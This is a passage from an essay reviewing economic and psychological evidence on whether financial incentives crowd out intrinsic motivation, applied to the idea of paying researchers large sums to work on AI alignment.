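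Cerasoli and colleagues found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when rewards depended directly on performance. They see this as a form of crowding out, but it could happen without anyone losing interest. If a bonus makes bored people work almost as hard as keen ones, interest will predict less about who does well. Cerasoli and colleagues also found that intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of quality and incentives the better predictor of quantity. One good idea in research can be worth more than fifty papers, so this is a reason to care about interest even if pay raises output. But these findings are correlations, and people may enjoy a task because they are good at it.

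Reviews differ on whether incentives improve performance. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, averaged 116 studies of individual incentives and found an improvement of 0.32 standard deviations. The improvement was larger for quality than for quantity and larger for more complex tasks, which is encouraging for the use of incentives in science.

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) were far more pessimistic in *Financial Incentives and Performance*. They collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals, covering school grades, charitable behaviour, games and work. They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, *t* / √(*t*² + *df*), where *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its imprecision) and *df* is roughly the number of observations. The average partial correlation was tiny, at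 0.046.

Cala and colleagues then corrected for selective publication. If researchers report everything they find, imprecise studies should miss the true value in both directions and have about the same average as precise ones. If researchers mostly report successes, imprecise studies will show larger effects, because a noisy estimate has to be large to be significant. Cala and colleagues found larger effects in the imprecise studies. They also found 29 estimates just above the usual threshold for a significant positive result and 4 just below it.

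They estimated the average without the bias by extending the trend to a hypothetical, perfectly precise study. With most of their methods, the estimate was about 0.02. When they also adjusted for differences between the studies, it fell to 0.01, and only laboratory experiments still showed a significant effect, of 0.07. Larger rewards did no better than smaller ones. They point out that no earlier psychology meta-analysis had made such a correction, which may explain part of the difference from Garbers and Konradt.

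This near-zero average is hard to reconcile with tasters who rated 62 percent more cookies, or with festival workers who brought in 80 percent more sign-ups. One reason for the discrepancy is that a partial correlation measures an effect relative to other variation, so a bonus could raise output substantially and still have a small partial correlation if people's output varies enormously for other reasons. Another is that the average includes outcomes such as blood donations and school grades, which people may be unable or unwilling to change for money.

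An average effect of zero isn't evidence of crowding out either. Money could have raised effort and reduced interest by equal amounts, but it could also have distracted people or had no effect on them. If crowding out were responsible, incentives should work less well on appealing tasks than on unappealing ones, but Cala and colleagues found little difference. They do cite a widely read 2010 meta-analysis by Weibel and colleagues that found such a difference, with incentives harming performance on interesting tasks.

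The evidence that payment reduces later free-choice activity is stronger than the evidence that it worsens performance while people are being paid. Incentives can greatly increase output that is easy to count, such as cookies rated or customers signed up, but they don't reliably improve every kind of performance.

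## How do economists explain payments that backfire?

The psychologists mostly looked for damage to motivation after a reward had stopped, whereas economists have usually asked whether people supply less of something while they are being offered money for it. This is harder to show because payment also gives people a reason to supply more (the price effect). Economists have argued longest about payment for blood.

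### Paying for blood

Titmuss compared the United States, which depended mostly on paid donors, with Britain, where donors were unpaid. He thought paid donors had a motive to hide infections and drug use, which made their blood more dangerous, and that a paid system wasted more blood and cost more per unit. Frey and Jegen also credit him with claiming that payment would make people less willing to give. However, Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, point out that he never predicted a fall in the amount of blood. He did cite a Soviet survey in which only 72 percent of donors said they would continue if their payments stopped. But we can't tell whether payment had changed their willingness to give, because we don't know how many would have given before payments began.

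Mellström and Johannesson tested the idea in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* with 262 students in Gothenburg who were not already donors. They invited each student to take the health examination that new Swedish donors must pass. One group was offered no payment, another was offered 50 kronor (about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. In the unpaid group 43 percent agreed, as did 33 percent of those offered only the money and 44 percent of those with the charity option. None of these differences was statistically significant.

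The women accounted for nearly all of the drop. Among them, 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent with it and 53 percent with the charity option, while about a third of the men agreed in every group. Mellström and Johannesson suggest that women cared more about looking generous, an idea they take from a 2006 model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. But they had not predicted a difference between the sexes, and they had too few students to test for one properly. When they adjusted for what the women were studying, the effect of payment narrowly missed statistical significance. Niza and colleagues add that larger trials did not find this pattern.

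Niza and colleagues pooled this experiment with four other randomized trials. The odds of donating were 22 percent higher with a reward than without, but the confidence interval ran from 9 percent lower to 63 percent higher. So they found no good evidence that rewards either reduce or increase donations.

Other field studies are much more favourable to payment. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and also ran an experiment. Rewards attracted more donors, and more valuable rewards attracted more still, without raising the share who were ineligible to give. A substantial part of the increase came from people who left neighbouring drives that had no rewards, so the national gain was smaller than the gain at the drives offering them. In *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, a study in Argentina,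 Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found that only the more valuable rewards brought in extra donations, again with no loss of safety.

These results are closer to Niza and colleagues' average than they seem. One of the pooled trials tested rewards of $5, $10 and $15. When Niza and colleagues used that trial's $15 results instead of its $5 results, their estimate rose from 22 percent higher odds to 85 percent higher, though it was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

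There is also some evidence about what donors do after a reward ends. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research* reports that Italian donors who received a paid day off work gave 40 percent more often per year. *Time for Blood* (Lacetera and Macis, 2012) found that donors who lost their right to the day off kept giving more often than before, perhaps because they had got into the habit. This is the opposite of an undermining effect. But *Rewarding Altruism?*, an experiment by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim with nearly 100,000 people, found that those who received a surprise reward were later less likely to donate than those who received nothing, whereas the surprise award in the nursery-school experiment did no harm.

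Titmuss's critics were right that rewards usually increase blood donations, or at least don't reduce them. But rewards may still have weakened donors' sense of duty, since the price effect can hide crowding out.

### Frey's model

Frey and Jegen set out a short model that keeps these two influences apart. Let *P* be a person's performance, such as the hours she works, and *E* an outside intervention, such as hourly pay. Her work brings her a benefit *B* and has a cost *C*, and both depend on *P* and *E*. Each further hour brings less benefit than the last and costs her more. She therefore works until the benefit of a little more work (the marginal benefit, Bₚ) equals its cost (the marginal cost, Cₚ):

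Bₚ = Cₚ

If the payer changes *E*, she adjusts her hours until the two sides are equal again. Both sides change directly because of the intervention, and also because she is now working different hours:

Bₚₑ + Bₚₚ × dP/dE = Cₚₑ + Cₚₚ × dP/dE

Here Bₚₑ is the change in marginal benefit when *E* rises, Bₚₚ is the change when *P* rises, and the cost terms work the same way. Solving for the change in her hours gives

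dP/dE = (Bₚₑ − Cₚₑ) / (Cₚₚ − Bₚₚ)

The denominator is always positive, because marginal cost rises with hours and marginal benefit falls. Whether she works more or less therefore depends on the numerator. Pay offsets some of the cost of working, so Cₚₑ is negative, and subtracting it gives a positive number, which is the price effect. Bₚₑ is the crowding term, which standard economics sets to zero. The intervention crowds out her motivation if Bₚₑ is negative and crowds it in if Bₚₑ is positive.

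Suppose the mathematician has worked *P* hours on her problem this week. She values another hour at 300 − 10*P* dollars, and it would cost her free time worth 200 + 10*P* dollars. Without pay, she stops after five hours, when both are $250. The foundation then offers her $80 an hour. Each dollar of pay offsets a dollar of cost, so Cₚₑ is −1, and the denominator is 10 + 10 = 20. If the pay did not change her interest, she would work 80 × 1/20 = 4 hours more.

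If each dollar of pay takes 25 cents off the value she puts on an hour of the work, the numerator is −0.25 + 1 = 0.75, so she adds 80 × 0.75/20 = 3 hours and works eight. Payment raises her output despite some crowding out. If each dollar takes off $1.50 instead, the numerator is −0.5, and she works three hours, two fewer than she did unpaid.

In this example the damage grows with every dollar, so a higher fee would only make the second case worse. Frey and Jegen's own diagram instead shows crowding out as a shift of the whole supply curve, and once a person has no intrinsic motivation left to lose, more pay produces more work in the ordinary way. They cite a study of Swiss volunteers by Frey and Goette that is consistent with this. Being paid at all was associated with about four fewer hours of volunteering, and larger payments with more hours, but at the median payment volunteers still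 worked less than they would have without pay.

No result could contradict the model unless we know the sign and rough size of Bₚₑ beforehand. If pay raises output, we can say the price effect was larger, and if pay lowers output, we can say the crowding term was larger.

### Frey's conditions

Frey argues that Bₚₑ depends on whether people find the intervention controlling or supportive. If it seems controlling, they feel less self-determined, because the reason for acting now comes from somebody else. Their self-esteem may also suffer, because the payer seems not to have noticed that they already cared about the work, and because they lose the chance to show it. A supportive intervention strengthens both self-determination and self-esteem.

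A researcher could call an intervention controlling only after seeing that it did harm, so the theory needs a measure of control that doesn't depend on the result. Frey and Jegen describe an attempt by Barkema, who studied 116 managers of Dutch firms in 1985. Closer evaluation went with longer hours when a distant parent company supervised the managers, had no clear relationship to hours when a board of directors did, and went with shorter hours when their own chief executive did. Frey and Jegen had expected this order, since supervision by someone a manager deals with personally should feel more like a judgement on him. But chief executives may also keep a closer eye on managers who are already slacking, which would produce the same correlation.

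Their examples of crowding in mostly involve trust and choice rather than money. A patient who had ignored repeated warnings to take her blood-pressure pills began taking them after a new doctor asked which time of day would suit her. Taxpayers concealed less of their income in Swiss cantons with more direct democracy. These cases make it plausible that respectful treatment strengthens motivation, but they are of little help to a foundation that wants to know whether payment can do the same.

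In *Policy consequences of pay-for-performance and crowding-out*, Frey (2017) again warned governments and charities to be very careful with performance pay. His warning concerns pay that depends on measured results, so it does not automatically apply to a generous salary.

### A nuclear waste store

Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published the Swiss nuclear waste survey, in which the offer of compensation cut acceptance by about half, in 1997. Even the smallest yearly offer to each resident was nearly half the median household's monthly income. A second survey, of 206 residents, showed a smaller drop, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

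Frey and Oberholzer-Gee used a questionnaire, so nobody received any money or had to live near the waste, and residents could say they couldn't be bought without giving up any money. Some may have refused in the hope of a better offer. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also asked the same people both questions, which encouraged them to reconsider a risk they had just accepted. Asking another group the same question twice, without mentioning money, would have shown how many people change their minds anyway.

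Blood donation gives a reason to take this objection seriously. Macis notes that the evidence against paying donors came from uncontrolled studies and later from surveys and hypothetical questions, and that field evidence on real donations contradicted it. Niza and colleagues report that donors in one Italian town said they would stop giving if offered ten euros in cash. Yet Italian donors who could get a paid day off gave more. The comparison isn't clean, because the donors in the town also said they would accept a ten-euro voucher, and a day off may seem more like a voucher than like cash.

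Later studies of waste sites have had mixed results. Oberholzer-Gee and Kunreuther asked 509 township supervisors in Pennsylvania about a real proposal for a radioactive waste site. Tripling the cash on offer lowered the supervisors' own support by 11 percentage points, after controlling for the extra public support they expected. No township volunteered, although the developer offered jobs, money and guaranteed house prices. This is evidence of behaviour rather than stated support, but it doesn't show whether any township would have volunteered without the offer. In a randomized choice experiment by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, economic incentives made people more willing to accept a repository. And in gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71 percent of Swiss respondents approved of rewarding the host region as long as the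 reward was not excessive. It is easier to approve of compensation for another region than to accept it for one's own, but the figure suggests that most people don't find the idea insulting.

### Fines for late parents

The best-known field experiment on the subject used a penalty instead of a payment. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (under $3) per child for a delay of more than ten minutes, at a time when a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, and the teacher who stayed got none of the money.

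Before the fine, the six centres averaged about 8 late arrivals a week. During the twelve weeks with the fine they averaged about 16, and in the four weeks after it ended, about 19. The four centres without a fine started at 10 and fell to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and admit that they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had thought the teacher was kindly doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. Once there was a price, they felt free to buy as much of her time as they liked. Most people who cite the study as a case of crowding out have this explanation in mind.

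The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected from the owner, not their conscience. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and a cautious parent might have feared that the owner would expel the child. Parents inferred from the fine that the owner was lenient and that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. They tested this gradually over a few weeks, found that nothing else happened, and came even later. When the fine ended, they had no reason to start fearing the owner again.

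This explanation accounts more easily for what happened after the fine was removed. If parents came late because they were paying for it, they should have felt some guilt again once the service was free. To explain why they didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They do offer some support from another experiment, in which students offered a tiny sum per correct answer did worse on IQ questions than students not paid per answer.

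In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and recorded each family separately. They also let the economist Ariel Rubinstein telephone the managers to ask about the study. Lateness rose again with the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who were often late before the fine. If the fine increased lateness mainly by making parents less conscientious, one might expect the biggest change in the most conscientious families. But parents with difficult jobs may have had more reason to be late and also felt guiltier about it.

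Both experiments used small fines. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to work, and they had the impression that parents were rarely late at American centres that charged heavily for each minute of lateness.

### What an offer gives away

In the information story, parents learn something about the owner from the penalty she chooses. Bénabou and Tirole (2003) developed a more general version of this idea for rewards in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*. They asked what a sensible person would conclude from being offered a reward, whereas Frey simply assumes that intervention lowers motivation.

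In their model a payer knows how unpleasant a task is, and a worker has only a rough impression of it, perhaps from friends or from a first attempt. If she tries the task, she succeeds with probability θ. Success is worth *V* to her and also earns her a bonus *b*. She accepts if

θ(*V* + *b*) ≥ *ĉ*

where *ĉ* is her best guess at the cost of the effort. The bonus makes the left side larger, which is the price effect. But *ĉ* depends on the bonus too. A payer who knows that the task is nasty suspects that the worker has heard bad things about it, and so offers more to overcome her doubts. The worker can work this out, so a larger bonus leads her to expect a nastier task.

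Suppose a worker is certain to succeed at a task, success is worth $30 to her, and the task will cost her either $20 or $60 worth of trouble. If only payers with the $60 task offer a $40 bonus, she can infer from the offer that her cost is $60. She still accepts, because $30 plus $40 is more than $60, but she stops when the bonus ends. Without the offer, she would have assumed that the task was the $20 one and done it for nothing.

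A payer who knows that a task is unpleasant would like to offer no bonus and let the worker assume the task is pleasant. In the full model, the worker also has her own impression of the task, which restrains him, because she will refuse to do it unpaid if she has already heard that it is unpleasant. Bénabou and Tirole also consider a version with two types of worker, where the payer knows the worker's ability better than she does. They find that a payer who thinks her weak sometimes offers a bonus and sometimes offers none, as if he thought her able. The lack of a bonus is therefore only mildly encouraging, while a bonus is clearly bad news about her ability.

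The model reproduces the pattern that psychologists reported, in which a reward increases work while it lasts and reduces motivation afterwards. It also implies that field data can mislead. Payers offer the most to people who would otherwise be least likely to work, so someone who only compares pay with effort may conclude that rewards backfire when they are helping. Frey and Goette say that this bias does not affect their volunteer results, but it is a reason to trust randomized experiments more.

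Bénabou and Tirole's account fits the Swiss survey if residents took the compensation as a hint of danger. It fits the puzzle experiments less well. Deci's paid students had already spent a session on the Soma cube and knew how much they enjoyed it, so they should have learned very little from being offered a dollar per puzzle. Toddlers who stop helping when the jingling cubes run out are probably not inferring the experimenter's motives either. Bénabou and Tirole concede that adults are usually better than children at interpreting such signals.

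### When a high offer is good news

A worker has good reason to treat a reward as a bad sign about the task or their own ability only if two conditions hold. First, the payer must know something relevant that the worker doesn't, which is common with children and people entering a new occupation but much less common in standard jobs where everyone gets the same advertised terms. Second, the payer must have more reason to offer the reward when the task is bad or the worker is weak.

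If that second condition is reversed, the same reasoning implies that the reward is encouraging. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a manager on a fixed salary whose firm puts her in charge of a new division and ties her pay to its results. The firm would not give a division to someone it doubted, so the performance pay comes with evidence of trust. Similarly, if only talented people improve at a task with practice, it is worth paying someone to start only if one thinks she is talented.

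An unpromised reward can also be good news. A university that gives a young professor a special pay rise after a productive year was under no obligation to do so. She cannot have been working for the rise, and she learns that people who can judge her work think well of it. (The Red Cross donors who gave less after a surprise reward had perhaps learned nothing flattering from a gift card.)

A large research fellowship most resembles a fixed sum that does not depend on success. Suppose a payer can judge a worker's ability better than she can. If he thinks she will probably succeed, he can afford to give her a large sum in advance and no bonus. A payer who expected her to fail would lose money by doing the same, so she can take the sum as a sign that he really believes in her ability. Deci's flat $2 payments could not have had this effect, because he did not choose the students he thought most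 able.

Bénabou and Tirole mention several limits to paying someone a fixed sum to signal confidence in her ability. The payment does not work in the same way when she instead doubts whether the task is pleasant or worthwhile. It also tends to attract people who want the money and don't intend to do much work. And someone who has just become much richer cares less about earning a further bonus, so she may be harder to motivate with money later.

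The mathematician could take a $5 million fellowship as a compliment or a warning. She might think that the foundation has studied hundreds of people and believes she could solve the problem. Or she might suspect that it has already asked many of her colleagues, who found the work miserable. But she has spent months of weekends on the problem, so she can't learn much from the offer about what the work is like. A colleague who had never looked at the problem could infer more from the offer, but he wouldn't yet have any interest in the problem for the payment to crowd out.

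## Do the size and form of a payment change its effect?

Most of the payments described so far were small, and most depended on doing a task or doing it well. Colbourn's idea of paying a mathematician $5 million for a year of her time, whatever she achieves, differs in both respects. Such a large payment might motivate her enough to make up for any loss of interest, or it might do harm of its own. Payment for her time also might not reduce her interest, even if payment for theorems would.

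### Very small payments

In *Pay Enough – Or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a test much like an IQ test. Every student received 60 shekels (about $17) for coming. The 40 students who could earn nothing more averaged 28.4 correct answers. Another 40, who earned an extra 0.1 shekel (about 3 cents) per correct answer, averaged 23.1. Students who earned 1 shekel per correct answer averaged 34.7, and those who earned 3 shekels averaged 34.1.

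Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern among 90 pairs of teenagers who collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1 percent of what they collected brought in 154, and pairs promised 10 percent brought in 219.

In both experiments, the drop from no payment to a token payment narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Much of it came from people who hardly tried. Nine of the 30 pairs offered 1 percent collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs, and eleven students offered 0.1 shekel got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six who earned nothing extra. But when Gneezy and Rustichini compared only the ten best pairs in each group, those offered 1 percent still collected less than the unpaid ones (316 shekels against 439). Rydval and Ortmann, whom Decision Science News quotes, point out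 that students' test scores varied far more within each group than between groups, so ability or diligence mattered more than pay.

These experiments measured performance, so they don't show whether anyone lost interest. Gneezy and Rustichini think the offer changed how people understood the deal. A student paid a flat $17 may feel that he owes the experimenter a decent try. If he is also offered 3 cents per answer, he may decide that an answer isn't worth the trouble. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) call this the "incomplete contract" interpretation, because the payment specifies something the original agreement left open.

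If that is right, even a sizable payment can be too small for what it is meant to compensate. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a professor might react worse to an extra $200 a month for moving to a smaller office than to no compensation. They expect the problem to be more serious when health or reputation is at stake. An eminent mathematician might react the same way to a sum that would delight a graduate student, if she thought it too little for leaving her own field.

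Most people don't seem to foresee this. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers. Each would earn 1 shekel for every correct answer and could pass on 0.1 shekel of it to the person taking the test. Forty-six chose to pay, which probably lowered the scores.

A large payment solves low output, but it may not preserve intrinsic interest. Huffman and Bognanno argue that the usual field comparisons are best at detecting crowding out from weak incentives, but they also found signs of it after a fairly generous bonus.

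### Very high stakes

Large rewards can also lower performance while people are still trying to earn them. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues recruited 87 people in a rural Indian town to play six games of memory, dexterity or ingenuity. They randomly assigned each person a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. The largest prize was about four-fifths of what an average person in rural India spent in a month.

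People playing for 4 rupees reached the top performance level in 25.6 percent of games, people playing for 40 in 22.2 percent, and people playing for 400 in only 6.3 percent. In a puzzle that involved packing nine metal pieces into a frame, nobody playing for 400 rupees reached the top level, compared with a quarter of those playing for 4 and a third of those playing for 40. The overall difference was highly significant, although the differences in some individual games were not.

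Psychologists call this choking under pressure. It is almost the opposite of losing interest, because the person is trying very hard but the effort gets in the way. Ariely and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A person may start to think consciously about a skill that works better automatically, as when a golfer worries about her swing. Strong motivation also narrows attention, which makes it harder to solve problems that require an unusual connection between ideas. Or the person may keep thinking about the money.

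Their second experiment helps to separate choking from low motivation. Twenty-four MIT students did two tasks, each for up to $30 and then for up to $300, or in the reverse order. One task was to press two keys alternately for four minutes, and the students did much better for the larger sum. The other was to find two numbers in a grid that added up to 10, and the students did somewhat worse for the larger sum. If the $300 had reduced their motivation, they should have pressed fewer keys as well.

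The third experiment tested the effect of an audience rather than of large payments. Students in Chicago earned 33 cents per anagram throughout, but solved an average of 1.16 out of three in private and only 0.67 in front of the other participants. A famous scientist on a well-publicised fellowship might also feel watched, even if her pay were guaranteed, and this could affect her work. However, a year of research would give her far more time to settle down than the students had in one minute with an anagram.

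Later experiments suggest that large payments do not always cause choking. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong, with a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus exceeded their typical monthly income. It made them spend about 40 percent longer on the problems, but in five of the six tasks they made about as many mistakes as before. They improved only on a short test of trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong.

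So the students did not choke, but their extra effort barely improved their performance. Enke and colleagues suspect that the students often lacked the right way of looking at a problem, which trying harder doesn't provide. Sixty-eight people with training in experimental economics had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by 25 percent on average. A funder might similarly overestimate how much paying for a breakthrough would help.

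Macera (2024), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses to high-powered incentives*, repeated the MIT number task with 293 Chilean students. Each student did it for a low payment and for one ten times as large, which could reach about $300. Students who had signed up without knowing the task solved 6 percent fewer grids for the larger payment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had answered an advertisement asking "Are you fast at adding up numbers?" solved 12 percent more for the larger payment, and those who could practise for up to 20 minutes solved 9 percent more.

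Established scientists have chosen their work and practised it for years, which suggests they would choke less often than the people in India. But a mathematician who moves to AI alignment loses part of that advantage, because much of her practice was on other problems. The students who answered the advertisement were also better at the task before any money was involved, so Macera can't show that choosing the task protected them.

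### What the payment depends on

According to cognitive evaluation theory, money that does not depend on the task shouldn't feel controlling. Suppose the mathematician will receive her salary whether she spends the morning on the alignment problem, an old conjecture or a crossword. She can't be working on the alignment problem to earn the salary, so it gives her no reason to feel that the work was someone else's idea. She also can't judge from her salary how well the work is going. The salary should therefore neither reduce nor increase her interest.

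The other forms of payment differ in how much they direct her and in what she can learn from them about her ability. The table shows how the theory applies to each.

| Form of payment | What she must do to get it | What it tells her about her ability | Likely effect on interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | Hold the post | Very little | About none |
| Payment for finishing | Complete the task | That she could complete it | Harm, perhaps partly offset |
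| Payment for quality | Meet a standard | That she did well or badly | Depends on the result and on how controlling it feels |
| Surprise reward | Nothing she knows of beforehand | Sometimes that others admire the work | None, or a gain |
| Tournament | Beat other people | That she won or lost | Harm, especially for those who lose |

Colbourn's $5 million would be riskier than a salary if dropping the problem meant the mathematician lost the money. A fellowship that let her change direction would be much closer to a salary, but the funder would be less sure that she would work on alignment.

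The theory is about interest, and a payment arrangement that protects interest may not produce the most work. Every student in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment received a fixed 60 shekels, including the "unpaid" group. That group did better than students who also earned a token sum per answer, but worse than students who earned an extra shekel per answer.

### Work that requires exploration

Answering test questions is a poor model of research because researchers have to decide whether to improve a method that works or look for a better one. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) built this choice into a game about running a lemonade stand. Players chose a location, a recipe, a colour and a price in each of 20 rounds. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The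 best location was by the school, but it needed a very different lemonade, so players who moved there were likely to lose money at first.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned the players to different contracts. One group got a fixed wage of 50 cents per round, another got half of all its profits, and a third got half of its profits from the last ten rounds only. Players in the third group could fail in the first ten rounds without losing pay, but they had a reason to learn from those rounds.

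| Contract | Players | Choices away from the business district, rounds 1–10 | Players at the school in round 20 | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | $1.02 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | $0.96 |
| Half of later profits only | 47 | 82% | Over 80% | $1.11 |

The third group did significantly better than both of the others. The fixed-wage group's lead over the profit-sharing group was not statistically significant.

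Profit sharing did not seem to make players care less. Players on that contract spent about as long on each decision as the third group, and longer than players on a fixed wage. They mostly used the time to adjust the old recipe, because every failed experiment cost them money. The more risk-averse among them tended to explore less. Performance pay can therefore discourage new ideas without crowding out interest.

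Players on the fixed wage were free to explore, but only 55 percent kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of the third group. Fixed-wage players tended to record either everything or nothing, and those who put in more effort found more profitable strategies. A fixed payment therefore seems to work best for people who already want to solve the problem, so it matters whom a funder chooses.

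Ederer and Manso also tested what happens when early failure can end the project. They told some players on the third contract that the game would stop after ten rounds if they had earned too little. Among those who got past that point, 45 percent finished at the school, compared with 65 percent when players knew they would receive compensation if the game stopped. A funder who promises five years of support but holds a strict review after one might discourage exploration in the same way. Some long-term funding for elite biologists tries to avoid this, though most of this funding is research money rather than personal pay.

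The contracts could have given players a hint, since a person who earns nothing for ten rounds may guess that she is meant to experiment. To test this, Ederer and Manso let 70 more players see both of the profit-based contracts and roll a die to decide which one they got. Of those who got the contract that ignored early profits, 69 percent still finished at the school. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The registry listed the work as ongoing in March 2026.

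### Paying for creativity

Many creative tasks, unlike running a lemonade stand, have no best answer. In *Incentives for creativity*, Erat and Gneezy (2015) asked people to design rebus puzzles, in which pictures and letters stand for a word or phrase. They compared no incentive with payment per puzzle and with a competition. Both incentives made people work harder, but payment per puzzle didn't make the puzzles more creative, and competition made them less creative. In separate analyses of men and women, only the women did worse under competition. In *How do Incentives affect Creativity?*, Eckartz, Kirchkamp and Schunk (2013) found that performance on a creative word task differed very little between a flat fee, payment in proportion to output and a tournament. People's own skill mattered much more.

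A funder who pays for creativity directly may not get better results. Erat and Gneezy, in *Erratum to: Incentives for creativity* (2016), describe an earlier experiment by Kachelmeier and colleagues in which some people were paid for both the number of puzzles they produced and how creative the puzzles were. They scored lower on that combined measure than people paid only for the number. Perhaps it is hard to be creative on purpose, or perhaps those paid for both produced fewer puzzles without making them much better.

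Results at work have been more encouraging. In *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas*, Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth (2014) studied a technology company that wanted better suggestions for its products and processes. The company randomly divided 19 teams into two groups and offered one group rewards for approved ideas. According to IZA's *How to make your employees creative*, employees could earn more if clients rated the idea a success.

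The rewards substantially improved the quality of the ideas. More people made suggestions, but each of them made fewer, so the total did not change. More people also kept taking part after the rewards stopped, and Gibbs and colleagues found no evidence of crowding out. This is one of the better tests, because the employees were doing real work and the company paid for quality. But a suggestion scheme is a small part of most people's jobs, and they may have had little interest in it to lose. The study also compared only nineteen teams.

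The evidence on competition is mixed too. *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) reports a field experiment with a life sciences company in which one large prize led to more novel work than the same money shared among the ten best entries. Both groups were competing for prizes, so this does not contradict Erat and Gneezy. A single prize may encourage competitors to take risks, since a safe idea that comes tenth earns nothing. Ytsma (2022) notes in *Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation* that studies of online contests for logos, novels and software have also had conflicting results on whether competition helps.

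### Which features make harm more likely?

None of these experiments tested a very large payment that did not depend on results. The people playing for a month's income had to succeed to get it, and the people on a fixed wage earned about $20. We can therefore only judge an offer like Colbourn's one feature at a time.

The evidence that rewards reduce interest is strongest when they are promised in advance for doing a particular task. Surprise rewards usually do no harm, but a funder can't use them to recruit anyone. Theory gives good reason to expect a fixed salary to be fairly safe, though there are too few experiments on payment for simply turning up to confirm this. Freedom to change direction should help for the same reason, but this is also mostly an inference from theory.

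Some evidence suggests that a token payment per result can lower output, but it is not strong, and the effect is not much of a worry when the offer is millions of dollars. Very high stakes can also lower performance on difficult tasks, though later experiments found less of this. That risk is a reason to avoid an enormous bonus for a solution, but not a generous salary.

Punishing early failure seems to be a mistake in exploratory work. Ederer and Manso's evidence for this is fairly strong within their game, but it still needs replication and a test on real research. Researchers agree much less about whether competition or payment for quality reduces creativity, which probably depends on the task and on who is doing it.

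## What happens when scientists are paid for their research?

Solving puzzles and running lemonade stands are very different from a research career. Economists have also studied working scientists, but they usually have to infer what scientists care about from the jobs they take and the papers they write.

### What scientists give up for freedom

Crowding out can only do much harm in science if scientists have strong motives besides money. Accepting lower pay for more freedom in their research would be one sign of such motives. This is hard to see in ordinary salary data, because the most capable scientists tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a firm that lets its biologists publish pays them $100,000, and a firm that keeps its results secret pays $90,000. The biologists at the first firm may still be giving up pay for freedom, because if they are more capable,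 each of them might have earned $110,000 in a job where they couldn't publish.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different job offers to the same person. He collected the offers that postdoctoral biologists (researchers with a recent doctorate, usually in temporary posts) had received before they accepted one. Among each biologist's offers, those that gave more room for science, such as the freedom to publish, tended to pay less. This was also true when he left out academic jobs, so it wasn't just a gap between university and company salaries. The pattern appeared only when he compared each biologist's own offers, as we would expect if differences in ability hide it in comparisons between biologists.

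Biologists seem to accept lower pay in exchange for scientific freedom, but some may be making an investment, since publications build a reputation that brings better offers later. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, point out that the motive matters to employers, because a scientist who simply values open science may accept lower pay for years, while one who is building a reputation will ask for more later or leave. In either case, Stern's comparison shows how biologists weigh money against freedom, but it can't show whether being paid more would change how they feel about science.

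Later surveys suggest that his average hides large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would refuse almost any sum to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists, some of whom even seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

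Candidates who thought themselves very able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money than others to give up publishing. They also wanted higher salaries when they could publish, so a firm can't expect to hire them for less by letting them do so. Sauermann and Roach think firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists at all without letting them publish. The candidates were answering questions about hypothetical jobs, and blood donors' answers to hypothetical questions didn't reliably predict what donors do. But PhD candidates about to enter the job market have at least had reason to think about salaries.

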